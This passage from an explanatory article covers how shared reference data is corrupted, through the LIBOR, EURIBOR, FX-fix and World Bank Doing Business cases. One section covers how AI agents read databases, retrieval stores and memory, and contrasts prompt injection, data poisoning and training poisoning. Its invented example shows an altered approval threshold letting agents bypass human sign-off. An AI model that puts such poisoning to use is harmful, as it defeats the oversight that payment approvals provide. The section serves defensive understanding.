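# Manipulating the shared reference data that AI agents rely on

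## What shared reference data is and how it can be corrupted

Reference data is the set of values, definitions, thresholds or records that many users consult but do not produce themselves. For example, a lender looks up an interest rate before working out what a borrower owes, and a payments clerk checks a spending limit in a company table. A published figure that people tie contracts or decisions to is called a benchmark. Sharing a source saves each user the work of measuring, but whoever corrupts the source misleads all of them at once, including those who checked everything else carefully. AI agents, systems that use an AI model to carry out tasks by searching, calling tools and taking actions, now depend on such sources too.

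*Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2015) explains why markets use shared figures. Its example is a forward contract for gold, which commits the buyer to pay the difference between an agreed price and the market price on a later date. The buyer and seller have opposite interests in how that market price is measured. Without an independent figure, they may dispute the settlement, resort to delivering physical gold, or never sign the contract. Once a benchmark exists, trading concentrates in contracts that use it, because busy markets are cheaper to trade in. Traders will accept a benchmark that fits their purpose imperfectly in order to trade in the busier market.

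The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, grew in this way. It was a family of daily interest rates meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. By 2012 it determined payments on contracts with a face value of at least 300 trillion dollars, according to the discussion paper for HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), the official British inquiry. That figure was rough, and other estimates ran as high as 800 trillion. Panel banks made their last US dollar submissions in June 2023, but LIBOR remains the best-documented case of how a shared value is created and where it can go wrong.

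### The five stages of a reference value

A reference value is defined, its inputs are collected, and it is then calculated, published and used. An administrator is responsible for defining, calculating and publishing it. For LIBOR, the administrator was the British Bankers' Association, a trade body.

LIBOR's definition required each bank on a panel to state the rate at which it could borrow by "asking for and then accepting inter-bank offers in a reasonable market size" shortly before 11 a.m. in London. The answer was an estimate, because a bank rarely needed to borrow in every currency and for every period on the same morning, and no rule required it to cite an actual loan. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025), which quashed two traders' convictions, the answer was a matter of opinion, and a bank typically picked it from a range of rates that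 could each count as true. A definition this loose makes it hard to tell a false answer from one that is merely convenient. An adversary who can change the definition can also change the result without falsifying any number. Banks estimated their own borrowing rate for LIBOR, but for EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro, they estimated what a "prime bank" would pay. Swapping one definition for the other could move the published figure even if every bank answered honestly.

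LIBOR's inputs came from submitters, the people or firms that supply figures to a benchmark. In 2012, twenty-four banks contributed, in panels of six to eighteen depending on the currency. They sent their figures between 11:00 and 11:10, drawing on brokers' quotes, derivatives prices and their own judgement. A bank could corrupt the benchmark by submitting a figure it did not believe, or by persuading another bank to do so. Duffie and Stein give two motives for this. A low figure made a bank look creditworthy, and a shift in either direction could make its trading positions more profitable. IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), guidance from the international body of securities regulators, adds that voluntary submission is a weakness, since a firm may choose when to contribute and which data to send. Using real transactions does not fully solve the problem, because a manipulator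 can then distort the transactions. The investigations into LIBOR dealt largely with the submission stage.

Thomson Reuters, a data company, collected the submissions, checked each figure against preset limits and then calculated the average. The checks mainly caught typing mistakes and large jumps because, according to HM Treasury's discussion paper, it was hard to specify in advance what a manipulative change would look like. An adversary at this stage would target the formula, the weights, the rule for discarding figures or the software that applies them. IOSCO also warns of attempts to influence the administrator's staff where they have discretion over the result.

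At about noon Thomson Reuters published 150 rates, one for each pairing of ten currencies with fifteen borrowing periods. Other data vendors passed them on, together with each bank's submission, according to *In the Matter of Lloyds Banking Group plc and Lloyds Bank plc*, a 2014 order by the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator. The rates thus pass through a chain of copies between the calculation and a reader's screen. Someone who alters one copy, or holds back an update so that yesterday's figure stays on display, misleads everyone who reads that copy, while the administrator's records remain correct.

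The last stage is use. Contracts had no standard way of referring to LIBOR, but many named a screen page, such as "LIBOR01", and a time, 11 a.m. in London, according to the final report of HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012). The parties to these contracts used whatever figure the page showed. An adversary at this stage can change which value the user picks up without altering the published value, for instance by redirecting a system to another page or an outdated file. A user can do similar damage by accident by mistaking a percentage for a number of basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

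### The LIBOR calculation

A benchmark's daily value is called its fix. LIBOR's fix was a trimmed mean. According to the CFTC, it was calculated by dropping the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaging the rest with equal weight.

Suppose sixteen banks submit 5.30, 5.31, 5.32 and so on up to 5.45 percent. The four lowest and four highest drop out, and the remaining eight average 5.375 percent. Now the bank that would honestly have submitted 5.34 submits 5.50.

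| Submissions | Lowest four, dropped | Middle eight, averaged | Highest four, dropped | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5.30 to 5.33 | 5.34 to 5.41 | 5.42 to 5.45 | 5.375 |
| One bank moves from 5.34 to 5.50 | 5.30 to 5.33 | 5.35 to 5.42 | 5.43, 5.44, 5.45, 5.50 | 5.385 |

The procedure discards the false 5.50, but the fix still rises. The false figure takes one of the top four places and pushes an honest 5.42 down into the eight figures that are averaged, where it replaces the 5.34. The sum of the eight grows by 0.08 and their average by 0.01, or one basis point. Any submission of 5.42 or higher would have had the same effect, so the bank does not need to submit a figure that stands out.

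Trimming limits the damage. If the bank had submitted 6.50, a plain average of all sixteen submissions would have risen by more than seven basis points, while the trimmed mean would still have risen by one. A single bank's influence also depends on its honest figure. A bank at 5.41 can lift the fix by only an eighth of a basis point, and a bank already at 5.45 cannot lift it at all. Banks can move the fix further by cooperating. If the banks at 5.34 and 5.35 both submit 5.50, the fix reaches 5.395.

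One basis point sounds trivial until someone multiplies it by the size of a contract. On a three-month contract over 10 billion dollars, counting three months as a quarter of a year, it is worth

10,000,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.25 = 250,000 dollars.

The side that receives the LIBOR rate gains this sum and the other side loses it. Duffie and Stein point out that LIBOR's popularity made such positions easy to build, because a deep market can absorb very large trades. Payments also change on every other contract tied to the same fix, including loans to borrowers who had no part in the trade.

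### How AI agents consult reference data

A language model by itself answers using what it learned in training and the text it is given. An agent combines a model with other software. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts as one or more models, a memory, tools that collect information, and tools that change things, for example by sending an email or writing a file. The software gives the model the task and everything gathered so far, and the model replies with a tool request or a final answer. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the gathered text, and repeats the process. A reference value therefore reaches the model as one more piece of text, and the model may base its next decision on it.

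An agent that searches the web can draw on any page the search engine returns, and its operator usually has no control over who wrote those pages. Document retrieval draws on a chosen collection, such as a company's manuals. In this method, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software compares the question with stored passages and gives the model those closest in meaning. To corrupt an answer, an attacker has to get a false passage into the collection and make it similar enough to the question for the software to select it.

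When an agent looks something up in a database, it calls a tool that sends a structured query, and the database returns the records that match. The database may be an ordinary set of tables or a knowledge graph, which stores things and the relations between them. Many agents reach such databases through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. An attacker only needs to be able to write to the right record, because there is no ranking to manipulate. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) argues that models treat the reply to such a query as an observed fact rather than a claim to check, and tests this on a knowledge graph of 42 million nodes.

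The remaining route is stored memory. Some agents save notes to use in later sessions so they don't have to repeat searches. If an agent saves a false value, it can retrieve that value from its notes even after someone has corrected the original.

Agents differ in how exposed they are to corrupted reference data. Kim and colleagues distinguish agents that use no outside data, agents that read only sources fixed in advance, and agents that read whatever they find, which gives them access to more knowledge but also exposes them to more risk. Of the five stages, an agent is normally involved only in use. An agent that can write to a shared database is also a submitter, and its mistakes become reference data for later readers.

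### False facts, false instructions and corrupted training

Someone who wants to mislead an agent can give it a false fact, give it a false instruction, or tamper with the model's training. These attacks work differently and need different defences.

In prompt injection, an attacker gives the agent a false instruction by hiding a command in a web page, an email or a document. The model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it follows the command as though it came from the user and does the attacker's task instead of its own. If the attacker supplies a false fact instead, the agent continues its task and follows its proper instructions, but works from a wrong value. Kim and colleagues list this separately as malicious data injection, and one of their examples is a false value for a sensitive financial parameter.

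Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues formalize the idea. Let G be a knowledge graph, T the tool that queries it and A the agent, so that the agent's conclusion is A(T(G)). The attacker changes G into G′ so that A(T(G′)) differs from A(T(G)). A and T are unchanged, and the agent's reasoning about G′ is internally consistent. Better reasoning alone does not remove the problem, because a valid argument from a false premise can still reach a false conclusion. The agent would need a reason to doubt the premise, such as a second source that contradicts it.

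Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the examples from which a model learns. The damage is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it can appear even in tasks where the agent consults no outside source, and correcting a database will not remove it. Reading a false fact at run time does not change the weights, so an agent that reads the source again after it is corrected gets the right value.

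Researchers classify these attacks differently. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats false data that passes for trusted data as a kind of indirect prompt injection, even though it contains no command. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, classifies them by the mechanism that decides the outcome. It counts a case as memory or retrieval poisoning only if the attack could not work without the corrupted store, which excludes a poisoned document that merely carries an instruction to the model. Different studies can therefore use different names for the same altered document, so it is safer to go by what the attacker changed than by the study's label.

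### A constructed example: the approval threshold

In this invented case, a company uses three AI agents: one pays suppliers, one refunds customers and one reimburses staff. All three are instructed to look up the approval limit in a shared table and to ask a human before making any payment above it. The limit is 10,000 dollars. Someone with access to the table changes it to 50,000.

| Payment (dollars) | Limit of 10,000 | Limit of 50,000 |
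|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Goes through | Goes through |
| 10,000 | Goes through | Goes through |
| 12,500 | Waits for a human | Goes through |
| 38,000 | Waits for a human | Goes through |
| 50,000 | Waits for a human | Goes through |
| 72,000 | Waits for a human | Waits for a human |

Every agent that reads the table now lets through payments above 10,000 dollars, up to and including 50,000. Three payments in this list fall in that range, totaling 100,500 dollars. The company's policy still sets the limit at 10,000, so the attack took place at the publication stage, in the copy that the agents read. A filter that searches incoming text for hidden commands would find none, because the new limit is an ordinary number, like the old one. The managers who approve payments would see fewer requests, but they would still receive those above 50,000 dollars and could mistake the drop for a quiet week.

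The altered table affects all three agents and any the company connects later, whereas a command hidden in a single invoice would have affected only the agent that read it. Once someone restores the figure, agents that query the table apply the right limit from their next payment on, but an agent that saved the altered limit in its memory may keep using 50,000.

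## What investigators and courts found about LIBOR and the currency fix

Around 2008, American and British regulators began investigating whether banks were distorting LIBOR. Many of their findings became public on 27 June 2012, when Barclays settled with the CFTC, the US Department of Justice and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator at the time. Barclays had altered its submissions for two reasons. From 2005, its derivatives traders asked its submitters for figures that would help their trading positions. From 2007, its managers had the submitters understate what the bank would pay to borrow, so it would not appear short of money.

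The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)* (2012) contains findings against Barclays, which consented to the order to settle the case, without admitting or denying its contents except where it admitted them to another authority. The regulators did not name the traders or submitters, or decide whether any of them had committed a crime. British courts later convicted nine people over LIBOR and EURIBOR, but had quashed eight of those convictions by October 2026. The regulators' findings against the banks remain in place.

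### Requests from traders

A derivatives trader with contracts that depended on a certain day's LIBOR knew how much they would gain or lose if it moved by one basis point. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), Barclays' submitters received at least 173 requests for particular dollar LIBOR figures between January 2005 and May 2009, as well as 58 for EURIBOR and 26 for yen LIBOR. At least 14 traders made these requests. In February 2006 the dollar traders emailed requests on 16 of the 20 days on which the bank submitted. They asked openly, and at least one would first shout across the desk to check that no colleague wanted the rate to go the other way. The CFTC quotes a submitter's reply to one request: "Always happy to help, leave it with me, Sir."

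On Friday 10 March 2006, two traders asked the submitter for a low three-month dollar LIBOR figure the following Monday. One of them said that the desk had about $80 billion of contracts depending on the figure and that 4.90 percent or lower would be ideal. That Monday, the submitter wrote to the other trader: "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting."

One basis point on 80 billion dollars for three months is worth about 2 million dollars. Barclays could have lowered the dollar fix by at most an eighth of a basis point by cutting its own figure from 4.91 to 4.90, because the fix was an average of eight figures. That would still have been worth 250,000 dollars on this position. The FSA concluded only that the requests created a risk of manipulation, and did not calculate how far they had shifted the published rates.

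EURIBOR was harder for one bank to move than LIBOR. At least 40 banks submitted rates, and the calculation discarded the highest and lowest 15 percent and averaged the remaining 28 or more. If one bank changed its submission by one basis point, the fix could move by at most one twenty-eighth of a basis point. Barclays traders sought help from traders at other banks, making at least 63 requests between February 2006 and October 2007, 56 of them about EURIBOR.

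The most elaborate effort targeted the three-month EURIBOR fix of 19 March 2007, which would determine the payout on a large set of futures contracts. The FSA traced the preparations to December 2006. In the days just before the fix, a trader on the Barclays desk asked the bank's own submitter and traders at several other panel banks for low figures. He also contacted a colleague who was bidding to borrow three-month money, and Barclays then stopped bidding. Less demand for cash could lower the market rates that submitters at every bank saw, and so lower their estimates without anyone asking them.

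### Understated borrowing costs

In the second half of 2007, banks in London almost stopped lending to one another for longer than overnight. Every bank's submission was public, so a high figure suggested that lenders considered the bank risky. On 3 September 2007 Bloomberg reported that Barclays' three-month submissions in sterling, euros and dollars were the highest on their panels, and asked what was happening at the bank. Barclays believed the other banks' submissions were too low, but its managers told its submitters to keep their figures close to those of the other banks and not to raise Barclays' "head above the parapet".

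On 29 November 2007, for example, Barclays' submitters planned to submit 5.50 percent for one-month dollars, when they saw market offers at 5.60. A submission of 5.50 would have been 20 basis points above the next highest bank's. After a conference call, Barclays submitted 5.30, the same as another bank on the panel. A few days later the senior dollar submitter warned his supervisor in writing that the bank was offering to pay 5.40 percent for one-month money while submitting 5.30. He called such figures "patently false rates". The instructions continued, and on 17 March 2008, after JP Morgan rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns, Barclays lowered its twelve-month dollar submission by 46 basis points in one working day.

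Traders wanted the rate higher on some days and lower on others, depending on their contracts, and usually obtained a change of one or two basis points. The reputational instructions were always to lower the figure, sometimes by 20 basis points or more, because managers worried about what people would read into Barclays' own submission. The CFTC found no evidence that Barclays lowered its submissions during the crisis to change the fix. Between September 2007 and December 2008, its three-month dollar figure was still among the panel's four highest, or tied with one of them, 89 percent of the time. But if several banks lower their figures to protect their reputations, the average falls whether or not any of them intends it, and lenders whose interest income is tied to LIBOR lose money.

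The CFTC and the FSA disagree about where the instructions came from. The CFTC attributes them to certain members of Barclays' senior management. The FSA says that senior managers voiced concern about the press coverage and less senior managers then gave the instructions, but that the origin of those instructions is unclear.

### How the practice came to light

Barclays' own staff gave some of the earliest warnings, though incomplete ones. On 29 November 2007 a senior manager in its treasury told the British Bankers' Association, which ran LIBOR, by telephone that panel banks including Barclays were submitting figures that were too low. In early December a Barclays compliance officer told the FSA that market conditions had distorted LIBOR and that some banks were behaving questionably. Neither man mentioned that Barclays' management had ordered its low submissions.

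Between November 2007 and October 2008, Barclays also discussed LIBOR in routine calls about market conditions with the FSA, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to the FSA, Barclays told all three that other banks appeared to be understating their figures, and occasionally commented on its own approach. Officials at both central banks therefore heard that the benchmark might be wrong well before the public had proof, but not that a bank was acting under a standing instruction. Barclays also once gave the FSA a false figure. A submitter had intended to report that the bank was paying 20 basis points above LIBOR for one-year money, but after he spoke to a manager, Barclays told the FSA that it was paying exactly LIBOR.

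The doubts became public on 16 April 2008, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that bankers suspected panel members of submitting lower rates than they paid to borrow. Barclays' senior dollar submitter told a manager by telephone that he was doing the same. He would have paid 2.98 percent to borrow that day and planned to submit 2.74. The British Bankers' Association reviewed the process between June and August 2008 and decided to keep it. When the crisis deepened that autumn, the Bank of England questioned a senior person at Barclays about Barclays' finances and its relatively high LIBOR submissions. The CFTC found that Barclays responded to this conversation and to market pressure by ordering its submitters to move their rates still closer to those of the other banks.

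The first settlement, with Barclays, came four years later. The CFTC (2012) listed its own penalty of 200 million dollars, 160 million dollars from the Department of Justice and 59.5 million pounds from the FSA. Barclays put the total at 290 million pounds in a statement republished by the financial news site Mondo Visione. Other banks settled later, including Lloyds in 2014.

### Why investigators needed documents

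Each bank's submissions were public, but they did not reveal what the traders were doing. The UK Supreme Court explained in its 2025 judgment on the convictions that a trader might gain from a high rate on one day and a low one on the next, depending on contracts that outsiders could not see. A submission of 4.90 percent instead of 4.91 looks normal. Economists had begun to look for suspicious patterns in the published figures, but a pattern cannot identify who asked for a number or show what the submitter believed.

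Investigators found evidence of manipulation in emails, instant messages, recorded telephone calls and calendar entries. One submitter set himself a calendar reminder to lower the three-month dollar figure at 11 a.m. on 18 December 2006. The FSA took 111 requests for dollar figures and checked whether Barclays' submission, and its rank on the panel, had moved in the requested direction since the day before. They had in about 70 percent of cases and had not in 14 percent, while the remaining 16 percent were unclear. For 42 EURIBOR requests, they had moved as requested in 86 percent of cases.

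The matches are weaker evidence than they look because the FSA did not compare them with days without a request. Submissions can rise or fall for ordinary reasons, so some would have moved in the requested direction by chance. The written replies are better evidence that the requests had an effect, but the submitters gave the FSA differing accounts. One said he had changed the figures by a basis point or two to suit the traders, but thought Barclays could still have borrowed at the rates he submitted. Another thought market data could justify the figures, and a third denied taking the requests into account.

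Most of this material was in the bank's own files, so investigators depended heavily on its help. Regulators gave banks reasons to cooperate. Barclays would have paid the FSA 85 million pounds if it had not settled early, and the Department of Justice's antitrust division granted it conditional leniency over contracts linked to EURIBOR. Such cooperation can produce a thorough record of what a firm did, but it also means that nobody tested the findings in a contested trial, which mattered when prosecutors charged individuals.

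The FSA found that Barclays had failed to observe proper standards of market conduct because its submissions took traders' interests into account, which the LIBOR and EURIBOR definitions did not allow. The CFTC also charged the bank with attempted manipulation, which does not require proof that the published rate moved. Neither regulator had to prove that any submitted figure was impossible.

### The 4 pm currency fix

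Traders can also distort a benchmark based on real transactions. The most widely used exchange-rate benchmarks were the WM/Reuters closing rates, which the administrator set at 4 pm in London. For major currencies, it sampled trades and quotes from 30 seconds before 4 pm to 30 seconds after and took the median. Fund managers used these rates to value foreign investments and often asked a bank to buy or sell currency for them at whatever the 4 pm rate turned out to be.

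Such an order leaves the bank with a risk. Suppose a client wants 500 million euros at the fix. The bank must supply the euros at a price it does not yet know, so it buys them in the market shortly before and during the window. If it pays 1.3000 dollars per euro on average and the fix comes out at 1.3004, it makes

500,000,000 × 0.0004 = 200,000 dollars.

If the fix is 1.2998, the bank loses 100,000 dollars. The bank's own purchases tend to raise the price, and they raise the fix if enough of them fall within the 60 seconds. The client then pays more for its euros.

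A dealer acting alone runs the risk that another bank has an equally large order to sell. Dealers at competing banks reduced this risk by sharing their clients' orders in private chat rooms. If two of them had euros to buy, they could both buy during the window, or one could pass an order to the other. If a third had euros to sell, that dealer could sell them to the buyers beforehand, so that the sale would not hold down the price at 4 pm.

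The CFTC found that Barclays' currency traders had at times tried to manipulate these rates between 2009 and 2012, both to benefit their own positions and to help traders at other banks. During some of those years, the CFTC was also investigating Barclays over LIBOR. The CFTC (2015) fined the bank 400 million dollars for manipulating and attempting to manipulate currency benchmarks, twice its LIBOR penalty. The agency's penalties against Barclays and five other banks over these rates totaled 1.875 billion dollars.

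LIBOR submitters gave estimates, so investigators and courts had to decide whether the submitters believed their own figures. In the currency cases, the prices came from real trades between willing buyers and sellers. The misconduct was the purpose of the trades and the sharing of confidential orders. Trading records can leave the purpose unclear, because a bank filling a client's order has a good reason to buy around 4 pm, and an honest purchase can push the rate as far as a manipulative one. Messages were therefore central to these cases too, but investigators and courts did not have to decide what a trader had thought the exchange rate was.

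The two methods can also work together. In October 2006, when Barclays traders wanted a high one-month EURIBOR, the bank's cash desk told them it would be borrowing that morning and hoped this would help. The loans would have been real, but other banks' submitters might have raised their estimates after seeing the rates on those loans.

### The prosecutions and the American reversal

Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) prosecuted 20 people over LIBOR and EURIBOR between 2013 and 2019. Juries convicted seven and acquitted 11, and two pleaded guilty. The SFO charged all of them with conspiracy to defraud, a common-law offence that covers agreements to cause others loss by dishonest means. Parliament created a specific offence of making misleading statements about benchmarks only in 2012.

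The case that eventually undid the convictions came from New York, where a jury in 2018 convicted Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black, formerly of Deutsche Bank, over dollar LIBOR. In a November 2005 email used as evidence, Connolly told the bank's submitter that his traders would prefer a higher one-month rate because they were due to receive it on about 15 billion dollars. The submitter had expected to submit 4.29 percent but submitted 4.295. The other seven figures in the average were all 4.29, so the fix rose to 4.29063. On 15 billion dollars for one month, the increase was worth about 7,800 dollars.

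In January 2022 an American appeal court reversed both convictions and entered acquittals. The prosecutors had argued that a bank borrows at the lowest rate on offer, so the LIBOR question had only one true answer on any day. The judges found from the trial evidence that a bank could often have borrowed at several rates. They held that if a bank could have asked for, received and accepted a loan at the rate it submitted, the submission was not false, whatever the reason for choosing it. The prosecutors had not shown that Deutsche Bank would have been unable to borrow at 4.295 percent or at any of the other rates in the case.

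The UK Supreme Court later pointed out a flaw in this test. A bank can always find someone willing to lend to it at more than the market rate, so if the test were taken literally, no submission could be false for being too high. A submission could in principle be false for being too low, but when nobody was lending for the period in question, prosecutors would have little hope of proving that the bank could not have borrowed at that rate.

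### The UK Supreme Court's reasoning

Tom Hayes had traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup. A London jury convicted him in August 2015, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, received a four-year sentence in 2019 over EURIBOR. After the American ruling, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent both cases back to the Court of Appeal. That court upheld the convictions in 2024, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed them on 23 July 2025.

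The Supreme Court rejected the Court of Appeal's view that the LIBOR question had a single right answer. The Court of Appeal had reasoned that a bank with offers between 2.50 and 2.53 percent would obviously take the one at 2.50. The Supreme Court agreed that a bank with those offers would do so, but a submitter normally had no offers and might honestly be able to say only that a loan would have cost somewhere between 2.50 and 2.53 percent. Submitting 2.50 every time would mean assuming the best possible outcome.

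A submission stated an opinion, so it was false only if the submitter did not hold that opinion. Whether someone holds an opinion is a question of fact, which the jury decides in a criminal trial.

The judge at Hayes's trial directed the jury that if a submitter let the bank's trading interests influence a figure at all, the law did not regard it as a genuine assessment of the borrowing rate, even if the submitter would have chosen the same figure without considering those interests. Hayes did not dispute that he had asked submitters for figures that would help him. His defence was that he had only asked them to choose the higher or lower end of a range of true answers. In one interview he gave the example of a rate that might be anywhere from 1.21 to 1.25 percent, and said that a request to submit 4 percent would have been wrong. The judge's direction prevented the jury from finding the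 figures genuine on this basis, so they had only to decide whether he had acted dishonestly.

The Supreme Court did not approve of the traders' requests. It accepted that LIBOR's definition did not allow a bank to consider its own commercial advantage, and it said that a jury might well infer from a trader's influence that the submitter did not believe the figure. But the judge was wrong to tell the jury that they had to draw this conclusion. The directions at Palombo's trial were less open to criticism, but they also treated the question as one of law.

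The court also said that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, and said the same of Palombo. This was not a finding of guilt, and the SFO decided not to seek retrials. According to *Criminal proceedings or matters concluded 2025*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the SFO's reason was that the defendants had already served their prison sentences.

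Hayes's lawyers had raised the point about the jury in his first appeal, in 2015. The Court of Appeal rejected it then and in later cases, and in 2024 it cited five of its own decisions against the argument. The Supreme Court opened its judgment by saying this history raised concerns about how well the appeal system deals with legal errors.

### The convictions quashed in October 2026

Five more former Barclays employees applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) in August 2025. The CCRC (2026) found nothing to distinguish their cases from those of Hayes and Palombo. It referred them to the Court of Appeal on 29 January 2026 (City AM, *Former City traders' fraud convictions overturned*, 2026). The court quashed all five convictions on 7 October. The SFO did not oppose the appeals (ABC News, *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed*, 2026).

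Christian Bittar, formerly of Deutsche Bank, had pleaded guilty, so no jury had received faulty directions in his case. The SFO maintained that his conviction was safe, but Bittar argued that he had pleaded on a mistaken view of the law. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction on 9 October 2026 and said it would give its reasons later, according to *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (Harris-Davison, 2026).

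| Person | Benchmark | Basis of conviction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Hayes | Yen LIBOR | Jury, 2015 | Quashed 23 July 2025 |
| Carlo Palombo | EURIBOR | Jury, 2019 | Quashed 23 July 2025 |
| Jay Merchant | Dollar LIBOR | Jury, 2016 | Quashed 7 October 2026 |
| Jonathan Mathew | Dollar LIBOR | Jury, 2016 | Quashed 7 October 2026 |
| Alex Pabon | Dollar LIBOR | Jury, 2016 | Quashed 7 October 2026 |
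| Philippe Moryoussef | EURIBOR | Jury, 2018 | Quashed 7 October 2026 |
| Colin Bermingham | EURIBOR | Jury, 2019 | Quashed 7 October 2026 |
| Christian Bittar | EURIBOR | Guilty plea | Quashed 9 October 2026 |
| Peter Johnson | Dollar LIBOR | Guilty plea, 2014 | Not among those quashed |

The remaining conviction is that of Peter Johnson, who made LIBOR submissions for Barclays. The FCA, which succeeded the FSA, records that he pleaded guilty in October 2014 and received a four-year sentence in July 2016. He was not one of the five men whose cases the commission referred in January 2026. In 2025 the SFO considered his and Bittar's convictions safe because both men had pleaded guilty. The Court of Appeal has since quashed Bittar's conviction despite his plea, which weakens that reason. How much it does so depends on the court's grounds, because Bittar may have succeeded on facts particular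 to his case.

### Proving that an opinion is false

The courts disagreed about what makes a submission false, and the outcome of a case can depend on which definition a court uses. In the invented examples below, a submitter believes the bank could borrow at between 2.50 and 2.53 percent and knows that the bank's traders want a high rate.

| What the submitter does | Directions at Hayes's trial | US appeal court, 2022 | UK Supreme Court, 2025 |
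|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the traders' wishes, then submits 2.52 as he would have done anyway | Not genuine | Not false | Not false if 2.52 was his opinion |
| Submits 2.53 to help the traders | Not genuine | Not false | False only if 2.53 was not his opinion |
| Submits 2.60 to help the traders | Not genuine | Not false, as the bank could have borrowed at 2.60 | False, as he did not believe it |

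The trial judge's rule was the easiest to apply, since prosecutors needed only to show that a trader had influenced the figure. But it made a figure improper even if the submitter sincerely believed it. The American test protects an honest submitter but allows almost any high figure. The Supreme Court's test matches the ordinary meaning of a false opinion, but it requires a jury to work out what someone was thinking on a particular morning years earlier.

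If LIBOR had required each bank to report the rate on its most recent loan, an investigator could have proved a submission false by producing the loan agreement. A bank whose loan was at 4.91 percent would have made a false submission by reporting 4.90, whatever the submitter's motives. Under the actual definition, 4.90 and 4.91 could both be true answers. The submitter who wrote that he should be posting 91 gave unusually direct evidence of his opinion, but an investigator cannot count on finding such a message, particularly once submitters know that regulators read their correspondence. Even with such a message, a defence lawyer could argue that the submitter considered both figures reasonable. One of the Barclays submitters made a similar argument when he told the FSA that the bank could have borrowed at the rates he had adjusted.

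Tougher penalties do not remove this difficulty, because under the offence Parliament created in 2012, prosecutors must still show that a statement was false or misleading and that the person making it knew this or was reckless about it. A vague definition also exposes honest submitters, who have no loan agreement to produce in their defence. In its settlement with Barclays, the CFTC required the bank to give its actual transactions the greatest weight in its submissions and to keep documents about them, so that investigators could compare the figure with something other than the submitter's opinion.

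## How a country ranking and an inflation index were altered

In the LIBOR cases, banks sent doubtful figures to a publisher that averaged them. A publisher can also alter the results it publishes. Investigators concluded that World Bank staff had altered *Doing Business*, a yearly ranking of countries by how easy they made it to run a company. Economists reached a similar view of the consumer price index published by Argentina's national statistics office.

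### How the Bank compiled its ranking

The 2020 edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 countries on 41 indicators, such as the number of days needed to start a company. According to the Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), about 490,000 data points fed into the scores each year. Staff sent questionnaires to experts in each country and turned their answers into scores, which three reviewers checked. Staff then circulated a draft within the Bank for comment, and the irregular changes came after that.

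### China in the 2018 edition

The fullest account is *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by lawyers at WilmerHale, a firm the Bank hired in January 2021. China had placed 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained that the ranking overlooked their reforms. The lawyers saw nothing improper in the complaints. But the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital at the time, and its leaders wanted to keep China's goodwill.

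In October 2017 the final draft put China 85th, because countries near it in the table had improved more. A manager approved the draft for printing on 16 October. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the ranking's managers how to raise China's position. Over three days, officials considered several ways.

| Proposal | Effect on China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | Rises to 70th | Dropped for political reasons |
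| Add Macao's data as well | Unknown, as the team had no data for Macao | Dropped |
| Score the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average | Score rises, but so do those of competing countries | Dropped |
| Change three of China's data points | Rises to 78th | Published on 31 October 2017 |

According to the lawyers, the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, took over the matter on 18 October, rejected the Hong Kong proposal, and then asked Simeon Djankov, an adviser who had helped found the ranking, to see the report through to publication. A few managers searched for data points open to "reasonable question" that they could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They chose one data point each for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes.

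The team chose to change China's credit indicator because it could defend a higher score without affecting any other country's. It had earlier given China only partial credit for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had such a law. Together, the three changes added nearly a point to China's overall score.

A trader who asked a LIBOR submitter for the top of a range of plausible rates was using the same kind of freedom. An outsider who examined only the credit score would have found it reasonable. The evidence of manipulation is that the managers changed the score after they saw the ranking, because they wanted a different ranking.

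### Three countries in the 2020 edition

By 2019 Djankov was a director in the economics department that produced the ranking. In August, a draft list of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. The lawyers found that Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. He sent an employee to Jordan to check its reforms, who reported that the data were correct. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. It added a point for the legal treatment of debts and cut the estimated time companies needed to comply with a new value-added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed that country's figure too, but it stayed in 16th place.

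In Azerbaijan's case, the team lowered the score. Djankov suspected the country's government of influencing the people who answered the questionnaires. The team confirmed most of Azerbaijan's reforms but left three of them out on his instructions. This lowered the country's score by nearly two points and removed it from the top improvers.

Djankov also brought forward a new method of scoring the protection of minority shareholders after he learned that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The method also affected many other countries. Managers later judged it technically sound and consistently applied, but said the department had introduced it too late in the cycle and without enough consultation. Someone can therefore manipulate a ranking with a sound method by choosing when to introduce it based on whose scores will fall.

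### How the changes came to light

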